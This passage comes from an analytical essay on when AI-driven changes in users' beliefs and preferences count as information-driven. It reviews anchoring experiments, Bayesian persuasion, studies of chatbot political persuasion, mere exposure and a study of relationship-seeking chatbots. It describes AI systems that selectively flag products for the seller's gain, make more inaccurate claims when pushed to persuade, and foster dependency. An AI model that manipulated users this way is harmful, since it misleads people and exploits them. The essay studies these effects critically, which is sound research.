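Carroll and colleagues concede that this depends partly on how little the model includes. A critic could say that a proper description would include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues reply that, in practice, it will be hard to get all of that information from people. They also admit that the verdict on Diana is open to dispute, because she may simply want to be left in peace.

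Asking what changed in Bob and Diana supplies some of the information missing from their choices. Bob's desire to see the material presumably depends on believing it, so one could ask him whether he would still want to see it if the theories were false. Diana probably knew all along that exercise would do her good. Her energy changed, so asking her to assume the facts about exercise would make no difference. The usual verdicts thus don't match a simple division between beliefs and preferences. Most people object to Bob's change, which may result largely from a change in belief, and welcome Diana's, which may involve neither belief nor basic preference.

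### Asking people directly, and paying them to be accurate

The simplest way to add to a record of choices is to ask people what they believe. Lena could score B's sound from 0 to 10 before and after her weeks with the assistant. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* similarly scores each shift in belief from −100 to +100, with positive numbers for a move toward the AI system's position. Participants also reported how much the answer influenced their decision.

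Stated beliefs can mislead. If Lena has grown fond of the brand, her liking for it or her wish for a respectable reason for having bought it may lead her to say that B sounds better. Her weights would have changed, but her answers would show a change of belief. Asking her what influenced her helps only if she knows, and someone who has seen a logo forty times may not. The order of the questions can also change what people say about their own values, according to research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite.

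Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to drop the loyal answer. A researcher could offer Lena €5 if she correctly guesses the share of listeners who preferred B in a blind test. But she may then report what she thinks the testers found, even if she expects to hear something different herself. If she owns B, she might also hedge by guessing a low share, so that she at least gets €5 if B turns out to be worse. This is the problem with Savage's condition again, because the money is worth more to her in one state than in another. Payment also works only where a researcher can check the answer, which is possible for the result of a blind test but not for how much Lena enjoys a song.

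Fixed-facts questions can also mislead. After reading the tests, Lena may be unable to imagine that B deserves only a 5 for sound. Suppose she settles on 6, halfway between the stipulated score and the one she believes. With her old weights, B would then lead by 0.6, and she would pick it about 65 percent of the time. Her weights would appear to have changed even though they hadn't.

She may also fill in facts that the question leaves out. If she thinks B is better made, she will choose it partly for that reason, even when the question gives its old scores for sound and prestige. Similarly, if she puts less weight on sound because she listens on a noisy train, this would look like a change of basic preference unless the question also said where she would be listening. Different answers show different basic preferences only if the question covers every fact relevant to the choice.

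One remedy is to remove the names and describe two unfamiliar products with the same scores, so that Lena can't use what she knows about B. But if she has become attached to the logo, removing the name hides the attachment the researcher wants to find. Asking with and without the names and comparing her answers is safer. Such questions are also hypothetical, and Lena may choose differently when spending her own money.

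### When a displayed rating moves people's own ratings

None of these aids can be applied easily to star ratings, a common kind of data. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on what happens when a system shows people its prediction of how they will rate something. Paying people for accuracy would not help here, because there is no objective standard for how much someone likes a television programme. The experimenters instead controlled what people could learn from the displayed number.

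They suspected anchoring, in which a number people just saw pulls their own estimate toward it. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them about quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. Their answers moved toward the number on the wheel, although everyone could see where it came from.

A recommender system's guess is a harder case because it might be informative. If the system has learned from thousands of viewers like Lena, its guess that she will enjoy a programme is some evidence that she will. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, an earlier workshop paper on the experiments, describes how the researchers dealt with this in the first experiment by making up the predicted rating. All 206 participants included in the analysis watched the same little-known sitcom episode.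 The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The rating was chosen at random, so it carried no information about the episode or the viewer.

| Rating attributed to the system | Shown before the episode | Shown after the episode | Shown before, with a warning that the system was at an early stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
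| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |

The figures are viewers' average ratings. Those who saw no number gave an average of 3.22. The invented numbers moved ratings by 0.70 points when people saw them before the episode and by 0.55 when they saw them afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that a high number makes people enjoy the programme more while they are watching. The researchers concluded that the anchor probably influences people when they are working out their answer.

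In the last column, the experimenters said that the system was still being tested and that its guess was tentative. If people drift toward any number in front of them, as they did with the wheel of fortune, this warning should make no difference. With the warning, the effect fell to 0.25 points, which was not statistically significant, and the 2013 article concludes that the effect is not purely numerical. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the workshop paper tests the effect separately with and without the warning but does not test the difference between the two. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts that difference at 0.45 points with a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance.

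The second experiment used a real recommender system, which chose for each of 197 people a programme they had not seen. Some people saw the system's true prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 points, and some saw no prediction. Since the programmes differed, the researchers compared each person's rating with the system's true prediction. On average, people rated programmes 0.40 points above the true prediction when they saw a raised number and 0.12 points below it when they saw a lowered one. Ratings averaged 0.13 points above the true prediction among people who saw it and 0.14 points above among people who saw no prediction. The groups who saw a number differed only in the arbitrary adjustment, so learning something true about the programme can't explain the gap between their ratings.

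The third experiment used jokes instead of television and gave each of 61 people many different adjustments, from 1.5 points down to 1.5 points up. Ratings moved by about 0.35 points per point of adjustment, roughly linearly. The strength of the effect varied a great deal between people, and a few people's ratings moved slightly in the opposite direction.

A system that learns from such ratings will seem more accurate than it is. If it overestimates how much someone likes an item by one point, and seeing the guess raises the person's rating by 0.35, the recorded error is only 0.65. The inflated rating then goes back into the system as evidence of what the person likes. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later examined whether different ways of displaying ratings could reduce the problem, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019).

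The experiments show that the displayed numbers shifted viewers' ratings, and that the information the numbers carried about the programme was not the cause. It is less clear what changed in the viewers. A viewer who gives 3.5 stars instead of 3 may have enjoyed the episode more, may have concluded from the system's guess that she must have enjoyed it more, or may have felt the same and picked a higher number. Numbers shown after the episode had similar effects, which makes a change in enjoyment less likely. If the warning really weakened the effect, that would suggest that some viewers took the guess as evidence and formed a belief about their own taste. Asking viewers a week later, with no number on the screen, whether they wanted to see another episode would help show whether anything besides the rating had changed.

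## When a change of belief counts as information-driven

A viewer who took an invented rating as a guide to her own taste gained a belief without learning anything, so a change of belief is not always information-driven. Lena now believes that headphones B sound better than A because of what the shopping assistant told her. Her change looks information-driven if it meets four conditions:

- What the assistant told her was true.
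- It was evidence that B sounds better.
- She would have moved less if the evidence had been weaker.
- The assistant's choice of what to tell her did not mislead her.

### True statements and relevant ones

Suppose the assistant makes up a listening test and tells Lena that B won. She may reason well from that claim, but it is a lie, so we wouldn't call the result learning. The requirement of truth keeps her change of belief from counting as information-driven.

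As it stands, though, the requirement also rules out too much. If a careful magazine misprinted 62 percent as 72, Lena would believe something false, but she would still be responding to evidence, because careful magazines seldom print wrong figures. The requirement also lets in some cases it shouldn't. An assistant that makes up test results will occasionally match the real ones by luck. Its statement is then true, but it would have told her the same thing whatever the testers had found, so hearing it gives her no reason to believe it. Her reason to believe a statement depends on how much more likely she was to hear it if it was true than if it was false.

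A fact is evidence for a conclusion if it is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures its strength. A listener's verdict is evidence about B's sound, but the number of colours B comes in is not. Suppose that seven in ten listeners prefer B if it sounds better, and three in ten if it sounds worse. Then each listener who prefers B multiplies the odds in B's favour by 7/3, and each who prefers A divides them by 7/3. If Lena starts at even odds and hears that seven of ten listeners preferred B, the three who disagreed cancel three of the seven. The other four raise the odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97 percent.

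### Moving by about the right amount

Lena could receive all this evidence and still not respond to it. Any chart might impress her, and she might have been just as sure after a test with two listeners. We can check for this by asking whether weaker evidence would have changed her belief less. The same question reveals that the toothpaste shopper isn't responding to evidence either, because people tend to find repeated statements truer even though hearing the same advertisement a tenth time adds no evidence.

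The condition should be that her belief changes by roughly as much as the evidence supports, not just that she would move less on weaker evidence. Someone who becomes 99 percent sure after one listener's verdict and 99.9 percent sure after ten does move less on weaker evidence, but is far more confident than the evidence justifies. People don't calculate probabilities while shopping, so "roughly" has to allow a wide margin.

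The condition can also fail for a reason unrelated to Lena's judgment. Suppose she read good tests and revised her opinion sensibly, but the assistant would have flattered her into the same opinion if the tests had been poor. She would then have changed her opinion just as much on weaker evidence, even though the assistant never actually flattered her. The comparison therefore has to hold fixed the way she actually made up her mind and vary only the evidence.

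### What the assistant leaves out

Now suppose the assistant has ten listeners' reviews comparing the two products. Three prefer B and seven prefer A, and it shows Lena the three. All three are genuine, and each is evidence for B. How sure she should be, starting from even odds, depends on how the assistant picked them:

| How the assistant picked the three reviews | Probability that B sounds better |
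|---|---|
| It drew three of the ten at random | 93% |
| It looked for three reviews that favoured B and showed those | 62% |
| It showed every review that favoured B, and Lena knows there are ten | 3% |

The middle figure is low because three good reviews are easy to find. Under the assumptions above, even a product that sounds worse will have at least three favourable reviews out of ten about 62 percent of the time, and a better one almost always will. In the last row, Lena can work out that the other seven reviews went against B.

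The reviews are the same in every row. Lena's evidence is that this assistant, given how it chooses reviews, showed her these three. She is misled if she takes them for a random sample when they aren't. The point about made-up test results was similar, because it also depended on what she would have heard if the facts had been different.

One-sidedness is therefore not a fault in itself. A juror knows that the defence lawyer will leave out whatever hurts the client, and allows for it. Balance does not guarantee a fair selection either. If the assistant had shown Lena three reviews for each product, she might reasonably have concluded that listeners were evenly split.

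### A buyer who knows the rule

Someone who allows perfectly for how evidence was selected can still be influenced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants. If it instead incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones, the judge convicts 60 percent.

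The same arithmetic applies to a shopping assistant that flags products as recommended. Suppose a shop sells 100 products, 30 good and 70 bad. The buyer cannot tell them apart and buys a product only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad, so without flags she buys nothing. The assistant's owner earns money on every sale, so the assistant flags all 30 good products and 30 of the bad ones. It has now flagged 60 percent of the stock, and a flagged product is good half the time, which is just enough for her to buy it.

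| What the assistant flags | Chance that a flagged product is good | Purchases if the buyer knows the rule | Purchases if she takes a flag as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 good products | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| The good ones and 30 bad ones | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| The good ones and 31 bad ones | 49% | 0 | 61 |
| Everything | 30% | 0 | 100 |

A buyer who knows the assistant's flagging rule limits how many bad products it can flag, because one too many would make every flag worthless to her. A buyer who takes a flag as proof that a product is good sets no such limit. If the assistant flags 60 products, half of them good, both buy all 60. The first correctly believes that each has an even chance of being good, while the second is wrongly certain that all of them are.

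The buyer who knows the rule meets all four conditions. Her estimate of the chance that a flagged product is good rises from 30 to 50 percent, as much as the flag warrants. But she gains nothing from the flags if, like the judge in the original example, she cares equally about both kinds of mistake. Without them she would reject everything and be right about 70 products. With them she buys 30 good products and turns down 40 bad ones, so she is still right about 70. The seller goes from no sales to 60. An information-driven change can therefore involve no deception and still benefit only the influencer.

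She is 50 percent confident in 60 products and certain that the other 40 are bad, so her average confidence is still 30 percent, where she began. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that sound reasoning requires this average to match her starting confidence and places no other constraint on her beliefs. For the buyer who takes flags as proof, the average is at least 60 percent. Somebody who knows how an influencer selects evidence cannot expect, before hearing it, to end up more convinced on average. If people regularly drift toward whatever the influencer wants, either they are not allowing for the selection or they were badly informed to begin with.

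Real shoppers seldom know the rule an assistant uses to choose reviews. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) restricts the theory to people who understand how the information they receive is produced. The theory also assumes that the influencer cannot hide an unwelcome result, whereas an assistant can leave out any review. Whether Lena's change of belief counts as information-driven depends on whether her guess about how the assistant chooses is roughly right.

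### Chatbots that persuade with facts

Two papers published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, give some idea of how people respond to an AI system that tries to persuade them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The conversations lasted three to five rounds. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

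In the American experiment, which had over 2,000 participants, preferences moved by a couple of points, according to Scientific American (2025). That shift is small, but across the experiments the effects were larger than those of typical political advertising, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The model was far less persuasive when the researchers barred it from using facts.

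This looks like good evidence that people were responding to reasons. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025) also reports that bots arguing for Trump moved Harris voters toward him, and bots arguing for Harris moved Trump voters toward her. The bots' sides were assigned at random. Participants who fully allowed for the bot's one-sidedness, and who already had a fair idea of what each side could say, would not have moved toward its candidate on average. But participants may not have had that idea. A Harris voter who reads mostly Harris's side may reasonably find the case for Trump better than she expected. The shifts could reflect people learning what the other side could say, a failure to discount for one-sidedness, or both.

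Simon took his figures from British research that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in all. The models argued for 707 political positions, and the conversations averaged nine minutes.

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The plainest told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts moved attitudes by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for the plain one. The appeal to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Adapting the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

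Hackenburg and colleagues then counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims in the conversations. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested, and for 75 percent among models that their developers had fully trained.

### How many of the facts were facts

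An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81 percent of the claims accurate, but claims tended to be less accurate where the AI was more persuasive. For one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical method to identify the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction. In those conversations the AI made an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conversations. People in the most persuasive conversations therefore heard roughly 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, about three times as many, and 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, about seven times as many. One could fairly say that they learned more,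 but they also picked up more errors and had no obvious way to tell which claims were false.

It is less clear whether the errors themselves persuaded anyone. The researchers instructed one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than before. They take this as some evidence that the inaccuracies are a by-product. This evidence is rather weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did.

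The *Nature* researchers told their models to be truthful, but the models still made inaccurate claims, and bots that argued for right-wing candidates made more of them. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary on both papers, Argyle points out that weighing evidence works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A bot that argues for one side can at best give them reliable information about that side.

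If people respond to evidence, false claims should persuade them less than true ones, at least where they have some way to notice the difference. Testing the sensitivity condition therefore doesn't require showing that false claims persuade better. The *Science* experiments were not designed to test this directly, but a later study by some of the same researchers is relevant.

### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

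Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI models against people with strong reasons to win. The four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and nobody was told whether their partner was a human or a machine. In the first three, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and the researchers compared the resulting attitude shifts with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

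| Persuader | Shift in attitude (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight hours of paid time preparing, and could earn bonuses. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

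The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length. Without these limits, it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With them, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7.

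Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from this that the AI's advantage came from the quantity of information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect prediction). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of attitude, and equally often with people feeling they had learned a lot. The share of false claims a partner made had almost no relation to whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up (correlation = 0.05).

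This is the most direct evidence here on whether people would have changed their views less if the evidence had been weaker, and it suggests that they would not have. It is correlational, because the researchers did not assign true and false claims at random. It also doesn't show that the participants were careless. Few people can check a statistic about hospital waiting lists in the middle of a chat, and most of what most persuaders tell them is true. It is therefore sensible to give some credence to a precise figure from an unknown source, though it is harder to defend giving the same credence to the thirty-seventh figure from a source one has no particular reason to trust.

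The researchers list three possible reasons why more claims persuade more, and their data can't separate them. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If the claims are true, a change that comes about in either of the first two ways can be information-driven. Judging by number was once a reasonable shortcut too, because a person defending a weak position tends to run out of things to say. But a language model can produce dozens of claims for either side, so a long list is about as likely whether the position is right or wrong, and its length is not evidence by the definition above.

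Two further results favour learning as the explanation. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). Part of the AI's effect also lasted, whereas it might have vanished if people had only been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Five to ten months later, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Still, most of the AI's effect was gone, and a later survey can't distinguish people who forgot a fact from people who were never much convinced by it.

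Slowing the AI down changed the number of claims and also gave people more time. A reader who gets a 294-word reply one second after sending a message has less opportunity to think of objections than one who waits a minute and a half for a 55-word reply, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. To separate the effect of time from the effect of the number of claims, an experiment would have to keep the long messages and make people wait for them.

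### Tone

The 304 participants in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* judged both factual claims and matters of opinion. The researchers varied how confident the AI's responses sounded (low, medium or high) and how detailed they were, measured by the number of citations, separate facts and statistics. Detailed, moderately confident responses changed people's beliefs most. Very confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but led fewer of them to change sides.

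Responding to detail makes sense if the details are true and relevant, and responding to tone makes sense if the speaker hedges only when in doubt. Here the researchers chose the tone, so it carried no information about the claim, like the invented ratings in the sitcom experiment. People could not have known that, and may have taken a measured tone as a sign of a careful source and a very confident one as a reason for suspicion. That works well enough with people, but an AI system can adopt either tone at will. In a fair number of cases people also moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on, and a change based on a misreading is hardly a response to the evidence.

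### Who argues back

If people test claims by arguing with them, it matters how much they argue. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with S. Jung, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position. Some participants believed they were talking to another person, and others believed they were talking to an AI.

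Those who thought their partner was an AI argued less. They used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI is harder to persuade. People in pilot studies rated it that way, often because they thought its position was hard-coded or that it could not really hold an opinion. People enjoy arguing partly because they might win, and they saw little chance of winning against an AI.

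Three variations support this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. When participants received a message that they could not answer, the AI's advantage disappeared.

The partner's label could be evidence, since someone might reasonably think that an AI has read more about exercise than a stranger has. But telling people that the AI is open to persuasion gives them no obvious reason to think it knows less about exercise, and it still reduced how far they moved. The same model was arguing in both cases, so the evidence did not determine how far at least one of the two groups moved.

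We can't tell from the experiments whether people judged the arguments better when they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. If arguing back is how people find the holes in a claim, those who thought they were talking to an AI, and so argued back less, accepted too much. But Tomaino also says that arguing strengthens people's existing opinions, because it makes them come up with reasons for what they already believed. On that view, those who thought they were talking to a human were too stubborn, and the others heard the argument out. A question like the best time to exercise has no right answer to measure either group against. The effect of thinking one's partner is an AI also can't explain the AI's lead over the debaters, because nobody in the experiments with debaters had been told which partner was the AI.

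Suspicion of a source can also keep people from correcting false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study in *PNAS Nexus*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and into the view that most academic economists hold. The researchers instructed it not to fabricate evidence. It persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. An informed person would discount what a partisan says, but here ChatGPT was arguing for the experts' view, and the people who discounted it most were the most likely to keep their misconception.

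## Repetition and habituation

People in those experiments could, at least in principle, weigh the persuaders' arguments, but Lena has no argument to weigh when the assistant repeatedly shows her a logo. Repetition alone can still change how much people like a thing, what they believe, and how strongly they want more.

### Liking what is familiar

The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even if nobody rewards them for it or tells them anything about it. In the 1968 experiments that made the effect famous, the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-looking characters and photographs of strangers, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People guessed that the words and characters they had seen more often had better meanings, and expected to like the more familiar strangers more. Zajonc varied which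 items people saw often, so the items themselves can't explain the difference. Robert Bornstein later pooled about 200 such experiments and found a modest average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking.

Much of this research uses things that mean nothing to the participants, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to Lena's case. People repeatedly saw pictures of invented but plausible products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each extra showing raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points.

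Repeating an ad too often can weaken its effect. *Headlines win elections*, a study of invented news coverage, reports that about ten presentations reliably produce the mere exposure effect, but that it reverses for some kinds of stimuli, especially after 30 or more. Earlier meta-analyses suggest that the effect on liking is smallest at around 40 presentations, so Lena's forty logos might do less for the brand than ten would have. The researchers chose 40 presentations to make their test demanding, and still found that mere exposure changed how people voted.

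The effect of repetition also depends on how pleasant something is at first. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), people smelled the same odours in several sessions. They came to find neutral and mildly pleasant odours more pleasant, but their view of unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change.

One explanation is that people do learn something, namely that the thing is harmless. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor account, in which a viewer first learns that a new stimulus is no threat and then, with too much exposure, gets bored. This fits the rise and fall, but it fits the odours less well, because learning that an odour is harmless would seem to increase liking most for the unpleasant ones. The rival explanation is that familiar things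 are easier to process, and that people find this ease pleasant. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* reports evidence for both explanations.

*Exposure Is Not Enough* reports from Bornstein's analysis that exposures of less than a second had a stronger effect on liking than longer ones, although a longer look would normally teach a viewer more. In the paper's own experiment, the effect appeared only when people were aware of what they had seen. So Lena can notice every logo and still come to like the brand more.

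What changed in her is less obvious. The simplest description adds familiarity to her model as a third attribute. Forty showings raise B's familiarity score but may not change how much weight she gives familiarity. On this description, her basic preferences haven't changed, and she has gained a true belief, that she has seen B before. But she has learned nothing about how B sounds or how long it lasts. We can distinguish this from a growing taste for prestige, because that taste would lead her to prefer prestigious speakers even from a brand she has never seen, whereas familiarity with B would not.

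### Believing what has been repeated

In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students how sure they were that various plausible statements were true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session. The average rating of those statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a 7-point scale, while ratings of the statements that were new each time hardly changed. The students had received no evidence for any of them. Psychologists call this effect of repetition the illusory truth effect.

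Knowledge does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what the participants knew. For example, people who could name the kilt correctly still rated the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots as somewhat truer if they had seen it before. A somewhat higher rating need not mean that they believed the claim.

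The usual explanation again involves ease of processing. People find a statement easier to take in the second time and treat that ease as a sign of truth, so the resulting change of belief is not information-driven.

Hearing the same claim from several people adds evidence if they didn't all get it from the same source. The toothpaste example suggests an experiment. One group of shoppers hears that the toothpaste whitens teeth from ten dentists who each tested it, and another hears one dentist's verdict ten times. The first group should become much more confident than the second if people respond to evidence, but the two should end up about equally confident if people respond to repetition.

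### Is a much-seen brand a safer one?

Someone could object that how often Lena has seen a brand is evidence of its quality. Bad manufacturers tend to go out of business, so a brand she sees everywhere has probably satisfied a lot of customers. On this view, her growing preference for B is a sensible inference, and calling it non-rational is unfair to her.

The objection is right when a good brand is more likely than a bad one to be seen repeatedly. Suppose a maker of good headphones has an 80 percent chance of lasting long enough for Lena to see its name forty times, and a maker of bad ones has a 40 percent chance. Seeing B's name forty times then doubles the odds that B is good, so if Lena started at even odds, she should now be 67 percent sure. But if the assistant shows B because the manufacturer pays it to, and bad manufacturers pay as readily as good ones, the forty showings are equally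 likely either way and her odds should not change. Payment can still be evidence of quality if only a maker that expects customers to come back can afford so much advertising.

So the same forty showings may be evidence or not, depending on why Lena saw them. To find out how she is responding, a researcher could decide the number of showings by lottery and tell half of the shoppers. Shoppers who had been inferring quality from familiarity should lose most or all of their preference for the brand once they hear about the lottery. If the shoppers who were told still like the brand as much as those who weren't, the inference did not cause their preference.

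The researcher should also ask shoppers how often they expect each product to break down, and then ask a fixed-facts question about which they would choose if A and B were equally reliable. A shopper who preferred B because she thought it was more reliable would no longer have that reason to pick it. If she still picks B, and her estimate of its reliability never rose, she has responded to the exposure itself.

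Shoppers who do both are still hard to classify. Lena might like B because it is familiar and then tell herself that famous brands are safer. She would say that B is less likely to break down, although that belief came from liking it. The lottery helps here too, because if she keeps the belief after learning that the brand was chosen at random, she did not infer it from how often she had seen the brand.

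### Wanting more and enjoying less

Repetition can also reduce enjoyment. Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of pleasure or displeasure to fade back toward its usual level. Among the experiments that Curmei and colleagues collect, students who stuck a sticker of their choice on an everyday object were 4.5 points out of 100 less happy with it three days later. Happiness with a song fell by 15 points between its tenth second and the end of its first minute, and looking at a painting three times for 15 seconds reduced happiness with it by about 12 points. These exposures were short, so they don't show how enjoyment changes when someone uses a product for a year.

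People may use something more and more while enjoying it less. Psychologists therefore distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually move together, but they diverge in severe addictions, and probably to a lesser degree in someone who keeps reaching for a phone that no longer entertains him. People's choices mostly reflect wanting. A rating given straight after the experience reflects liking more closely, though many other things also affect the rating.

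A smoker can crave a cigarette without thinking that cigarettes matter, so his craving is better described as part of his cognitive state than as a basic preference. His purchases therefore don't show that he now cares more about smoking for its own sake.

In 1988, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy offered a rival reading, the theory of rational addiction, which extends Stigler and Becker's account of stable tastes. The addict in their theory has fixed tastes and foresees how using something today will affect him later. Past use lowers his overall satisfaction but makes another dose more valuable to him.

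Suppose an evening is worth 10 to a man without a chatbot and 13 with it. After a month of nightly chats, an evening is worth 5 without it and 11 with it. The chatbot used to add 3 to his evening and now adds 6, so he is keener to use it, even though his evenings with it are worse than they were. Under the theory, he can therefore want the chatbot more and enjoy his evenings less without any change in his tastes.

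It also predicts that someone who looks ahead will start cutting down as soon as he hears that the price will go up next year, because the habit is about to become more expensive. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found in 2001 that smoking did fall when American states had announced tax rises that had not yet taken effect. But they also showed that smokers with poor self-control would cut down in advance too, provided they looked ahead, and that such smokers might welcome a tax that made them stop. Evidence that people look ahead is therefore not enough to show that they chose the habit rationally.

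Even if the man chose it knowingly, he did not learn that the chatbot was better than he had thought. Rational addiction is an alternative to the explanation that his tastes changed, but it does not justify a company in calling the change information-driven. One could test directly whether users foresee this change by asking new users to predict how much they will use and enjoy the chatbot in a month, then comparing their predictions with what happens.

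### A month with a friendly chatbot

The best data on liking and wanting in AI use come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the chatbot act either warm and eager for a relationship or cool and formal by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at different strengths. They randomly assigned people to a version of the chatbot and to conversations about either personal matters or government policy.

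After each conversation, people rated how engaging and how likeable the model was from 0 to 100, as measures of liking. They also rated how helpful it was, which the researchers treated as a separate judgement of usefulness. At the end of each week, they said how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which was the main measure of wanting.

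The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and partly because they came to like the others more. Sadness at the end of the week was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew faster with them. People who had used these versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial answers. A separate group that had only one session showed no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

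The results give little support to the idea that participants simply learned that AI companionship is good for them. They did not find the warm versions more helpful than the cool ones, at the start or later, and a month with the warm versions produced no detectable improvement in emotional or social health by comparison. Participants may still have valued the company for some reason that these scales don't measure.

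Kirk and colleagues also followed each person's liking and wanting over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own, because ratings vary from day to day and some people would show this pattern by chance. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, about one more person showed the pattern. The evidence for that difference is moderate (one-sided p = 0.025).

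The measure of wanting also has weaknesses. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sorry to see something end without being drawn to it. The researchers paid participants to come back, so they could not observe who would have returned unpaid. They did let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44 percent did, but the warm versions as a group did not differ reliably from the cool ones.

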